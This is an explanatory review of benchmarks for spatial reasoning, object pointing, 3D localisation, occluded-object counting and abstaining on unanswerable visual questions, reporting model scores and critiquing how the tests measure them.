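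*MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with one to three conditions, which could be an attribute, a position or a comparison. People wrote 4,500 of these questions about photographs, each with four answer options. A question with all three conditions might ask for the farthest rectangular object in front of a seated person. Half of the questions used the camera's viewpoint, and half used the viewpoint of a person in the scene. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of conditions, both averaged over all 37 models and for three individual models.

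| Model | Camera: 1 | Camera: 2 | Camera: 3 | Person: 1 | Person: 2 | Person: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 models | 66.2 | 55.2 | 42.1 | 31.9 | 24.0 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, thinking on | 88.4 | 81.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 76.4 | 63.6 | 55.7 | 65.6 | 49.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking on | 79.6 | 70.1 | 57.5 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking off | 76.4 | 59.2 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 21.9 | 13.9 |

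Guessing would score 25%, so the average model did worse than chance on questions that used the person's viewpoint and had two or three conditions. Unreadable replies may explain some of this. Many models probably also answered from the camera's viewpoint, which reverses left and right when the person faces the camera.

Thinking raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 3, 11 and 14 points as questions from the camera's viewpoint grew longer. On those with three conditions, all four sizes of Qwen3-VL gained between 6 and 14 points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained about one, but all four sizes of InternVL3.5 lost between one and four. GPT-5.2 rose from 18.0% to 55.7%, but its score without thinking was below chance, so some of the gain may come from more valid replies.

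In one example, three models' reasoning included the condition that the object be in front of the person, but the models then chose the farthest rectangular object in the whole picture. A model can apply "rectangular" and "in front of" in either order, but it has to apply "farthest" last. Similarly, the rightmost red mug on the example table is the small red one, but a model that selects the rightmost mug before checking color gets the blue one and has no red mug left to choose. Lee and colleagues describe only the rectangular-object case in detail, so it is unclear how many errors arise this way.

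The models also had to draw a box around the object they had chosen. A stricter score counted an answer as right only if the box was right too, meaning that its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Under this score, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.7% to 40.6% overall, GPT-5.2 with thinking from 57.9% to 11.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking from 45.1% to 3.2%. The team takes right answers without a good box as a sign of shortcuts, but drawing boxes is a separate skill, which the team notes GPT-5.2 and the Claude models lack. Their low scores therefore don't show that they guessed, only that they could not have given a robot a usable box.

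Training on 6,791 similar questions raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 37.8% to 62.9%. The model gained 0.2 to 2.8 points on five other spatial tests, so most of what it learned was specific to this kind of question.

### Right once and right every time

The models in MultihopSpatial date from 2025 and early 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* covers newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that keep the same logic but change, for example, the objects or the picture. About 58% of the questions include an image. Every model answered every question six times.

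The single-try score is the average share of right answers. The reliability score is much stricter. It estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all. If *c_j* of the six answers to question *j* are right, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer among the 24 lowers a family's score from 100% to 33%. The table shows results for five models at their highest reasoning settings. The vision families test skills such as counting, naming colours and following arrows.

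| Model | Single try | Reliability, all families | Reliability, spatial | Reliability, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 55.8 | 51.5 |

Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's overall reliability by about four points. The spatial scores are also imprecise because they cover only 27 spatial families. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 100%.

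The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores understate how well models do on everyday questions. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. People answered those original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models do on a single try.

The study concludes that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but mostly fail to use it consistently. It bases this on the finding that almost every model solved at least one question in nearly every family. This is a weak test, because a model can pass it while always getting one of a family's four questions wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to do this. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so almost all of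 its errors must come from about a dozen questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, consistent failures and occasional slips each cause about half of the lost reliability.

Different models often fail on the same question. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. That question drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together drew only 11. Something about its picture or wording was hard for nearly all the models, so asking again would not have helped much.

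Visual perception errors account for 73% of all wrong answers. The largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question. Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the tested models, assigned these labels. Gemini 4 Carbon agreed with it on the cause in 84% of cases and found nearly the same share of perception errors.

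More reasoning made the models more reliable on spatial questions but hardly changed their counting. From low to high reasoning settings, reliability rose by an average of 13 points on questions about how objects are arranged and by 2 points on counting. Three Gemini models used no thinking tokens at their lowest settings, so their scores at those settings come closest to single-pass results. With thinking, Gemini 4 Argon's reliability rose from 53% to 72% on the spatial families and stayed at 67% on the vision families. Some of the spatial families are text puzzles without a picture. The weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash improved on both, from 5% to 35% on the spatial families and from 15% to 29% on the vision families. Its low setting, which used about 1,000 thinking tokens, produced the whole gain on vision.

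## Picking out described objects in a robot's camera view

A robot told to fetch the small red mug must first work out which part of its camera picture the instruction refers to. Researchers test this step without moving a robot arm by asking a model either to list how the objects in the picture are arranged or to mark the described object or place with a point.

### Listing every relation in a scene

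*EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, Refinath S N and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that uses pictures from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop robot tasks. In the ten tasks it uses, the robot moves a black bowl onto a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place each time, such as next to the plate, on the stove or in the top drawer of a cabinet. The seven objects in the scenes include a second black bowl as a distractor. A fixed external camera shows the whole table, and a camera on the robot's wrist moves with the arm.

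The models received one picture, the task description, the names of the objects and eight relations: left of, right of, in front of, behind, on top of, below, inside and contains. They had to write triplets such as "bowl, is left of, plate". Seven objects form 42 ordered pairs, and the simulator supplies one correct relation for each. For the wrist camera, only visible objects count, which leaves an average of about 17 triplets.

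The score is F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing triplets:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct triplets}}{\text{triplets listed} + \text{triplets in the reference}}$$

A model that lists 30 triplets for an external picture and gets 15 right scores 30/72, or about 0.42. The two bowls look alike, so the team also scored each answer with the bowls' names swapped and kept the better result. The table shows six of the ten models.

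| Model | External camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MomaGraph-R1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

These scores are low. Choosing at random among left, right, in front and behind for each pair would score about 0.25 or slightly less on the external pictures, and six of the ten models did worse.

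Jaber and colleagues conclude that the models choose plausible relations but attach them to the wrong ordered pairs. They cite a measure called coverage, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.97 and MomaGraph-R1 0.95. But high coverage is very easy to achieve, because a relation counts as covered if the model used the same relation word anywhere in its answer. A model that wrote each of the eight words once, about any objects, would get a perfect score. Reversals, which are triplets with the right objects in the wrong order, are better evidence of binding errors. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest reversal rate, 0.29. The models also rarely got both halves of a pair right, such as the bowl being left of the plate and the plate being right of the bowl.

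The way the simulator labels relations probably causes some of the errors. If a plate is 20 centimetres to the left of a bowl and 15 centimetres behind it, the simulator accepts only "left of", because that distance is larger. "Behind" is also right in ordinary English, but it counts as an error. The directions follow fixed axes in the simulated room, whichever way the camera faces. The wrist camera turns with the arm, so a model can lose credit for correctly describing what that camera shows. This makes the lower scores for the wrist camera hard to interpret.

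The pictures are also only 128 × 128 pixels. Unless the team enlarged them, Qwen2.5-VL would represent the whole scene with about 25 visual tokens. LIBERO stores the external pictures upside down, which swaps left and right for any model that receives them that way.

Averaged over the models, the external-camera scores differed by relation:

| Relation | F1 | Inverse relation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
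| Left of | 0.28 | Right of | 0.28 |
| In front of | 0.23 | Behind | 0.22 |
| On top of | 0.20 | Below | 0.19 |
| Inside | 0.19 | Contains | 0.15 |

"Contains" was the hardest relation, but this result comes from a single pair of objects, the bowl and the cabinet, in the only task with a drawer. The team wrote a special rule for that task, which labels the bowl "inside" if it overlaps enough with the cabinet in the picture. The bowl could keep that label for a moment after the robot has lifted it out. A similar rule for the other tasks can label a bowl "below" the cabinet when it is actually in front of it. The low scores for these relations therefore reflect unreliable labels as well as mistakes by the models.

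Jaber and colleagues also recorded 257 episodes of a person steering a real SO101, a low-cost robot arm, through similar tasks. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro list the relations in this footage, but they had no correct lists to check its answers against, so all the scores come from simulation.

In a final experiment, the team tested whether a correct list of relations helps a robot. They added the simulator's list to the instructions for two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, and ran each on ten altered tasks, 50 times per task. The list raised π0.5's success from 46% to 76% on one task and lowered it from 44% to 24% on another. In 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the robot failed every attempt with or without the list. Neither VLA had learned to use such lists in training, so a correct description of the scene may help them little in this form.

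### Marking an object or a free space

A point is more directly useful to a robot than a list of relations, because the arm can reach for it. An answer is right if the point falls inside an outline of the target that the model cannot see. If a model gives several points, its score is the share that fall inside. Three tests of this kind appear in many papers:

- RoboRefIt asks for a described object. *VL-Grasp* (2023) introduced it with 50,758 descriptions of objects in 10,872 pictures of cluttered rooms, many of them deliberately ambiguous. *HiFi-CS* (2024) notes that the pictures come from only 187 scenes.
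- Where2Place asks for a free space. Yuan, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboPoint*, collected 100 photographs of homes and offices. One group of people wrote an instruction for each photograph, and a different group outlined the space it described.
- RefSpatial-Bench asks for an object in 100 photographs and a free space in another 100. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *RoboRefer*, designed it for longer descriptions. Over 70% of its questions take more than one step of reasoning, and some take five.

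One Where2Place instruction is to find a spot "on the rightmost white plate", which has a bowl on part of it. The model has to find the white plates, choose the one farthest to the right and mark a part of it that the bowl does not cover. If it chooses the correct plate but marks the middle, the mark may land on the bowl.

The general models of 2025 located free spaces less accurately than objects. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on RefSpatial-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 47% of the objects and 24% of the free spaces correctly. It did well with colours and positions in the picture but poorly with distance, for example when finding the second-farthest object. Their own two-billion-parameter model, RoboRefer, scored 52% on objects and 54% on free spaces after training on a large set of spatial questions and points. On 77 photographs with combinations of relations absent from its training data,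 RoboRefer scored 42%, compared with 27% for Gemini.

### Scores from 2026

*RoboPIN* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues) and *Embodied-R1.5* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues), both published in June 2026, contain wider comparisons. The last two rows of the table add newer general models, with scores from *Anvil* (2026) and *Robo3D-VLM* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). All scores are percentages.

| Model | Published | RoboRefIt | Where2Place | RefSpatial-Bench |
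|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 2026 | 44.7 | 39.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 29.2 | 34.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2026 | 38.4 | 49.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | June 2026 | 86.1 | 67.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | June 2026 | 83.6 | 64.0 | 42.2 |
| RoboPIN (4B) | June 2026 | 89.0 | 62.0 | 50.5 |
| Embodied-R1.5 (8B) | June 2026 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | October 2026 | – | 61.5 | 65.5 |
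| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 86.9 | 61.5 | – |

In the June results, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were far behind the robotics-trained models and behind the small general-purpose Qwen3-VL models. Newer general-purpose models do better. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest RefSpatial-Bench score in the table, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches the robotics-trained models on RoboRefIt, but both are still well below Embodied-R1.5 on Where2Place.

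The ranking is approximate because scores for the same model vary widely between papers. On Where2Place, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, 49.6% in both June papers and 42.4% in *Anvil*. The June papers share several authors, so their matching figures are not independent. Some of the RefSpatial-Bench scores in *Anvil* also cover only the photographs in which the model is asked to pick out an object, which were the easier half for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

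Differences in coordinate format may explain part of this variation. Some models give positions in pixels and others on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so a scoring program written for one format will misplace a correct point given in the other. Yuan and Huang's team warns that these differences make comparisons between papers unreliable and has built a shared scoring program that converts the formats.

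A low pointing score is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstood the description. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged almost the same on the team's eight tests of spatial questions, at 67.3% and 67.0%, but on nine pointing tests GPT-5.4 averaged 26.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B 59.2%. GPT-5.4 evidently understood many spatial relations but could not turn them into accurate points. Jia and colleagues similarly found that some models often put their marks off the objects they were counting.

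### What the specialised models gained from training

Embodied-R1.5 is a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B, so comparing the two can show what the training added. Embodied-R1.5 scored 5 points higher on RoboRefIt, 10 on Where2Place and 12 on RefSpatial-Bench. The average over the nine pointing tests rose from 59.2% to 72.8%. Training on examples of correct answers accounted for 9.8 points of this increase, and reinforcement learning added the other 3.8.

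During reinforcement learning, when the training data gave a single correct point, the reward depended on the distance *d* between that point and the model's, in thousandths of the picture's size:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{150-d}{110}\right)\right)$$

A point within 40 units of the correct point earned the full reward, one 95 units away earned half, and one 150 units away earned nothing. This graded reward gives the model useful feedback on near misses, but it can reward a point on the wrong object. If two mugs stand close together, a point on either one may earn the full reward. When the data included an outline of the target, the model earned credit only for points inside it.

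Training did not require the model to reason before answering. The model learned to write out its reasoning for planning tasks but to give coordinates almost immediately in pointing tasks, where more reasoning earned no extra reward. Its pointing scores are therefore close to single-pass results.

The first time RoboPIN mentions an object in its reasoning, it must write the object's name, an identity number, the picture the object appears in and its coordinates. Later steps refer to the object by its number. This is meant to stop the model from reasoning about one duck, for example, and then pointing to another.

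The written reasoning helped much more with questions than with pointing. After the first stage of training, before the model learned to write this reasoning, it averaged 57.0% on spatial questions and 66.0% on pointing. When it learned to write the reasoning, its score on questions rose to 62.0% but its pointing score fell to 63.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the two scores to 67.7% and 67.9%, which left pointing only about two points higher than after the first stage. On Where2Place, the finished model did worse than the original Qwen3-VL-4B.

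### Right points and wrong answers

RoboPIN writes down points for the objects it reasons about, which let Huang and colleagues check whether correct points lead to correct answers. They used EmbSpatial-Bench, a test of spatial questions about indoor scenes. When the model had marked an object wrongly, 29.2% of its answers were wrong, compared with 13.2% when its points were correct. Wrong points may not explain the whole difference, because difficult pictures could cause both kinds of error.

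The same figures show only a loose connection between correct points and correct answers. The model answered correctly in about 71% of the cases with a faulty point, so it did not always need the right location. It also answered wrongly in about one in eight of the cases where its points were right.

In a pointing test, a model can point to the correct object even if it ignores part of the description, as it can with GQA's filter questions. RoboRefIt reduces this problem by including similar objects that differ in their positions. A stronger check would be to change "rightmost" to "leftmost" and see whether the point moves, similar to Song and colleagues' reversed questions.

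These three tests need an outline to score against, so every question has a target. Someone may ask a robot for a green mug that isn't there, and a model that always marks something would send the arm to the wrong object. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) includes absent targets in its own test of 2,591 questions about robot scenes. The test also requires models to find the same object in pictures from two cameras, which a robot needs to do when it switches from an external camera to the one on its wrist.

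### From the picture to the room

A point in a picture gives only a direction from the camera. The target could be anywhere along that line, so the robot also needs to know how far away it is. If *u* and *v* are the point's coordinates in the picture and *d* is its depth, its position in space is

$$\mathbf{x} = d\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

where *K* describes the camera's lens and picture size. An error in *d* moves the position towards the camera or away from it but does not change where the point appears in the picture.

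Qi and colleagues built Robo3D-Bench, released in November 2026, to test models on all three numbers. Its 800 pointing questions cover described objects, spatial relations, parts to hold or use, and places to put things. An answer is right only if the point lies within 5 centimetres of the target in space and falls on the target in the picture. For an object one metre straight ahead, a depth error of more than about 5% makes the answer wrong. The table compares the results with two of the earlier tests.

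| Model | RoboRefIt | Where2Place | Robo3D-Bench points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 61.5 | 9.1 |
| Embodied-R1.5 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 8.5 |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | 84.6 | 70.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.6 | 64.0 | 3.8 |
| MiMo-Embodied | 82.3 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| Robo3D-VLM | 89.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

Robo3D-VLM is the team's own model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It barely beats Embodied-R1.5 at locating objects in the picture but leads by more than 60 points at locating them in 3D space. The team says the other models often point to the right place in the picture but misjudge its depth by more than 5 centimetres.

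The comparison strongly favours Robo3D-VLM, because it also receives a measured or estimated position in space for each part of the picture. The other models had only the picture and the camera's settings. The team trained several versions of its model on the same data, which helps to separate the effect of this extra input from the effects of training:

| Version of Robo3D-VLM | Where2Place | Robo3D-Bench points |
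|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Without the positions in space | 73.8 | 41.5 |
| Rewards based only on the picture | 74.6 | 52.6 |
| Without written reasoning | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Without written reasoning or reinforcement learning | 63.5 | 45.2 |

Without the extra input, the model still scored 41.5%, so about half of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from training alone. A general model could probably improve a lot if it were trained to estimate depth. Rewards that checked only a point's position in the image left the Where2Place score almost unchanged but lowered the 3D score by 19 points, because they gave full credit to points at the wrong depth. Written reasoning added about two points on Where2Place and five on Robo3D-Bench.

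Models can be good at comparing distances without being able to measure them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.3% on the relative depth questions in BLINK, a test of visual perception. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra answered 92.8% of questions about relative position correctly, but only 27.4% of those about distance. There were only about 83 questions of each type, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. No model in that comparison scored above 34% on distance.

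Models with low scores on Robo3D-Bench may still be useful for guiding a robot, because many robots have a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel. Yuan and Duan's team uses these measurements to turn RoboPoint's marks into positions in space, so the model never has to estimate depth. Qi and colleagues did not convert the other models' points this way on Robo3D-Bench. The method would work for a mug in plain view, but a depth camera measures only the nearest surface, so it cannot supply the position of a spoon behind a kettle, or of the empty space above a block where the robot should put the next one.

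## Counting objects that are partly covered

A depth camera cannot measure what is behind a kettle, but a person can often work it out. Someone who sees half a plate beside the kettle assumes that the rest is hidden behind it and that the plate is round. Psychologists call this inference of an object's hidden part amodal completion. People also do this with groups of objects. If the kettle hides one corner of a full muffin tray, most people will count the hidden muffins too.

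*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can count objects when some are hidden. The objects in each image form a regular pattern, and a black box covers some of them. The model has to give the total, assuming the pattern continues behind the box. This task is broader than amodal completion in the usual sense, which is inferring the hidden part of a partly visible object. The box can hide whole objects, so the model also has to complete the pattern. In other tests of hidden objects, the model has to say which object is in front or what would remain if one were removed, but a count is easier to check.

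The team used two sets of images. The first contains 924 photographs of 92 kinds of object, such as cups, cans and bread rolls. Each photograph has 61 objects on average, and a box hides 14 of them. The team placed each box by hand so that enough of the pattern stayed visible. The second set contains 1,250 synthetic images of 5 to 15 dots or squares arranged in a rectangle, circle or triangle. The box hides just under three of ten objects on average. Every image also has a version without the box.

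The six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, could write out their reasoning before answering, so these are not single-pass scores. For comparison, three students counted the objects in 100 covered images from each set.

### A grid with six objects covered

Suppose 20 cups stand in four rows of five, and the box covers the three rightmost cups in each of the top two rows. The lower rows still show that there are five columns, and the two leftmost columns show that there are four rows. The model can see 14 cups, but the right answer is 20.

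For each image, Pothiraj and colleagues divided the difference between the true count *t* and the model's answer *a* by their sum:

$$\text{Error} = 100\% \times \frac{|a - t|}{a + t}$$

They then averaged the errors over all the images. A reply without a usable number counts as a 100% error. Here is how some wrong answers would score on the grid of cups:

| Answer | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
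| 14 | 17.6% | Counted the visible cups and ignored the hidden ones |
| 16 | 11.1% | Took the grid to be four by four |
| 19 | 2.6% | Missed one cup, either visible or hidden |
| 24 | 9.1% | Added a sixth column |
| 26 | 13.0% | Counted the whole grid, then added the hidden cups again |

GPT-4o probably made the last kind of mistake with a photograph of 42 nuts. It multiplied six by six to get 36, added nine for the hidden part and answered 45.

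A single answer seldom reveals what caused it. An answer of 19 has two possible explanations, and a model that detects only 13 of 20 cups but hallucinates seven more gets the right total by luck. The error scale also makes mistakes look small. A model that answers 14 when there are 20 cups has missed 30% of them, but its error on this scale is only 17.6%.

### Covered and uncovered images

The table shows the error for each version of the images, so lower is better.

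| | Photographs, uncovered | Photographs, covered | Synthetic, uncovered | Synthetic, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 3.8 | – | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 23.5 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23.8 | 30.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| Molmo 7B | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2 8B | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
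| Average of the models | 22.0 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 15.6 |

Every model counted less accurately with the box, but most of the error was present without it. On the photographs, the models' average error was 22.0% when they could see every object, and the box added less than six percentage points. This comparison probably understates how hard it is to infer hidden objects, because the box also leaves fewer visible objects to miscount.

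If the box hides *h* of *N* objects, a model that counts the visible objects perfectly and ignores the rest has an error of *h*/(2*N* − *h*), or about 16% for a typical synthetic image. The six models averaged 15.6%, so as a group they did no better than this. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL individually did better, so they evidently allowed for the hidden objects at least some of the time.

Molmo seems to have left hidden objects out of its counts. Some of its errors were replies without a usable number. When the researchers let it retry those questions, its error on the synthetic images fell to 2.9% with all the dots visible and 15.9% with a box hiding some of them. It could count visible dots almost perfectly, and its error with the box was almost exactly what counting only the visible dots would produce. In another test, the researchers asked only for the number of hidden objects in the photographs.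 Molmo's error was 96.8%, close to the 100% that a model gets for answering zero or not answering at all.

The team also tested CountGD, a specialised network that counts only visible objects, on 149 photographs that were not in its training data. Adding the box raised its error from 3.2% to 10.3%, which was still lower than any VLM's. The team then gave CountGD's count to the VLMs, so they only had to add the hidden objects. The VLMs improved but still did worse than CountGD alone. Either their estimates of the hidden objects made CountGD's count less accurate, or they failed to use it.

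### Separating miscounting from failure to infer

To separate the two causes of error, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three models extra information about the covered photographs. In one test, the prompt listed the coordinates of every visible object, so the model only had to infer the hidden ones and calculate the total. In another, it listed the coordinates of all the objects, so the model only had to count the list. In a third, an image generator filled in the covered area before the model counted the objects. The table shows the error in each case.

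| Model | Uncovered | Covered | Visible objects listed | All objects listed | Covered area filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 19.0 | 29.3 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| InternVL2 8B | 26.2 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 31.1 |

Giving GPT-4o a list of the visible objects lowered its error by 5.6 points, and adding the hidden objects to the list lowered it by another 6.3. Finding the visible objects and inferring the hidden ones therefore seem to have been about equally hard for GPT-4o, although the box had raised its error by only 1.4 points. For the other two models, adding the hidden objects lowered the error by about eight points. InternVL2 still had an error of 17.5% when it only had to count the objects in a list, which means that much of its error was unrelated to vision.

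The separation is only partial. The coordinates of the visible objects also show the spacing of the pattern, which makes the hidden objects easier to infer, because a model can use arithmetic instead of sight. Inferring hidden objects from the picture alone may therefore be harder than these differences suggest.

The filled-in images helped Qwen2-VL but slightly raised GPT-4o's error. The team suggests that GPT-4o could already infer the hidden part fairly well. But this result is harder to interpret, because the image generator sometimes drew the wrong pattern, which would make even a perfect counter miscount. GPT-4o also had little room to improve, since it did almost as well with the box as without it.

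The models make some of the errors because they fail to recognize the pattern. When four of them had to say whether synthetic objects formed a rectangle, a triangle or a circle, their average accuracy was 80% without the box and 69% with it. But a model can recognize a rectangle and still get the number of rows wrong. GPT-4o also favoured certain totals, such as 8, 9, 10 and 12. When a covered image contained 13 objects, it answered 12 in 32 cases and 13 in seven. GPT-4o may have been choosing a plausible grid instead of working out the one in the picture, since 12 objects fill a neat grid and 13 do not.

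Error on the synthetic images depended more on the number of hidden objects than on the total number of objects. This is some of the better evidence that hidden objects caused difficulty beyond ordinary miscounting.

### Later results

The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) lists CAPTURe among several recent tests of counting with hidden objects. It concludes that leading VLMs often match or beat specialised counting networks when the VLMs locate the objects first. CAPTURe's results don't support this, since the specialised network CountGD beat every VLM tested, including Molmo, which points to objects as it counts.

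Later work on CAPTURe's photographs has focused on specialised networks. In *Beyond Visible Evidence*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) extended CountGD with a component that reconstructs the image features behind a cover. The original CountGD was off by an average of 15.0 objects per photograph, and the extended version by 10.7. Most of the improvement came from training on covered images, which reduced the error to 11.4 without the new component. The paper's percentage errors are not comparable with those in the tables above, because its figure for the original CountGD is more than three times the one Pothiraj and colleagues report.

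*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested newer VLMs on a related task. It included 103 questions about heavily overlapping objects in photographs and 182 plain counting questions. Every object to be counted should be at least partly visible, so the model has no pattern to continue. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct counts.

| Model | Plain counting | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|
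| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1 | 34.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.7 | 65.0 |

The newer Qwen models are much better at both tasks, but they still score more than 20 points lower when objects overlap. The two sets use different photographs, so the gap may partly reflect other differences, such as how crowded the scenes are. Turning on thinking raised the Qwen3.5 models' average score across all 20 question types by 11 to 15 points. This test did not include GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

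### When the picture cannot settle the question

In CAPTURe, the visible part of the pattern determines the answer. In other images, the visible evidence is often not enough to determine it. For example, if a cabinet completely hides a footstool, a photograph may not show whether the footstool is nearer than the sofa, and the right response is to say so. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs decline to answer such questions.

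The team built simulated rooms in which every question had a clear answer, then made some questions unanswerable in one of two ways. In the occlusion test, they placed a piece of furniture between the camera and an object. If part of the object remained visible, the model was supposed to answer as usual. If the furniture hid it completely, the correct response to questions about its position, distance or size was "Cannot determine". In the perspective test, they moved the camera towards one of two similar objects, such as two chairs, so that the nearer one looked larger, and then asked about the objects' sizes.

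The prompt told the models to choose "Cannot determine" if the picture did not contain enough evidence. It allowed only a one-letter reply, so the older models answered in a single pass, but the newer ones may have done hidden reasoning first.

The abstract of the first version, from May 2026, gives an average accuracy of around 30% under occlusion and below 10% under ambiguous perspective. The eight models' individual scores on the unanswerable questions average 29% for occlusion, which matches the abstract, but 18% for perspective. Only three of the eight models scored below 10% on perspective.

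The first two columns of the table come from the revised October version. They show how often each model declined when an object was fully hidden, and how often it was right to decline. The last column comes from the May version and shows how often each model picked the most informative of five views in the perspective test, where guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Declined when the object was hidden | Right to decline | Picked the best view |
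|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4 | 61.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4 | 50.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45.5 | 50.4 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 | 45.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.4 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.3 | 54.0 | 18.5 |

About 22% of the occlusion questions were unanswerable, so if a model declined at random, about 22% of its refusals would be correct. All eight models did better than that, so they responded to the missing evidence to some extent. GPT-4o declined most often, but more than half of its refusals were on answerable questions. Its refusal rate for hidden objects nearly doubled from 32.8% in the May version to the revised one. The revision changed how the team decided which objects were fully hidden, but this does not obviously explain the increase, because the other models' rates rose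 by about seven points at most.

GPT-5.4 rarely declined to answer, even without a picture. In the May version, it declined 13% of the questions about hidden objects when given no picture and 20% when given one. Its low score may therefore reflect a tendency to choose an answer more than a failure to detect that something was hidden. Gemini 3 Flash made more use of the picture, declining 14% of these questions without it and 44% with it.

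In the perspective test, by contrast, pictures made the models less likely to decline unanswerable questions, perhaps because a misleading picture still appears to show the answer. GPT-5.4 declined 44% of these questions without a picture and 23% with one, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 42% to 6%. A careful viewer can allow for distance and work out the true size relation, so the October version accepts that answer as well as "Cannot determine". On 300 of these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer that matched the distorted view 53% of the time, gave the true relation 34% and declined 7%.

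It made the same mistake with real rooms and household objects. The team showed it 35 pairs of similar objects from two viewpoints, each closer to a different object. For 23 pairs, its two answers contradicted each other, and each time it favoured the object that looked larger.

### Learning to decline and choosing another view

Instructions can make a model more cautious but also less accurate. When told to check first whether there was enough evidence and whether the viewpoint might be misleading, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 30% of the questions about hidden objects, up from 8%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66% to 55%. The new prompt also let the model write out its reasoning, so the effect may not come from the checks alone.

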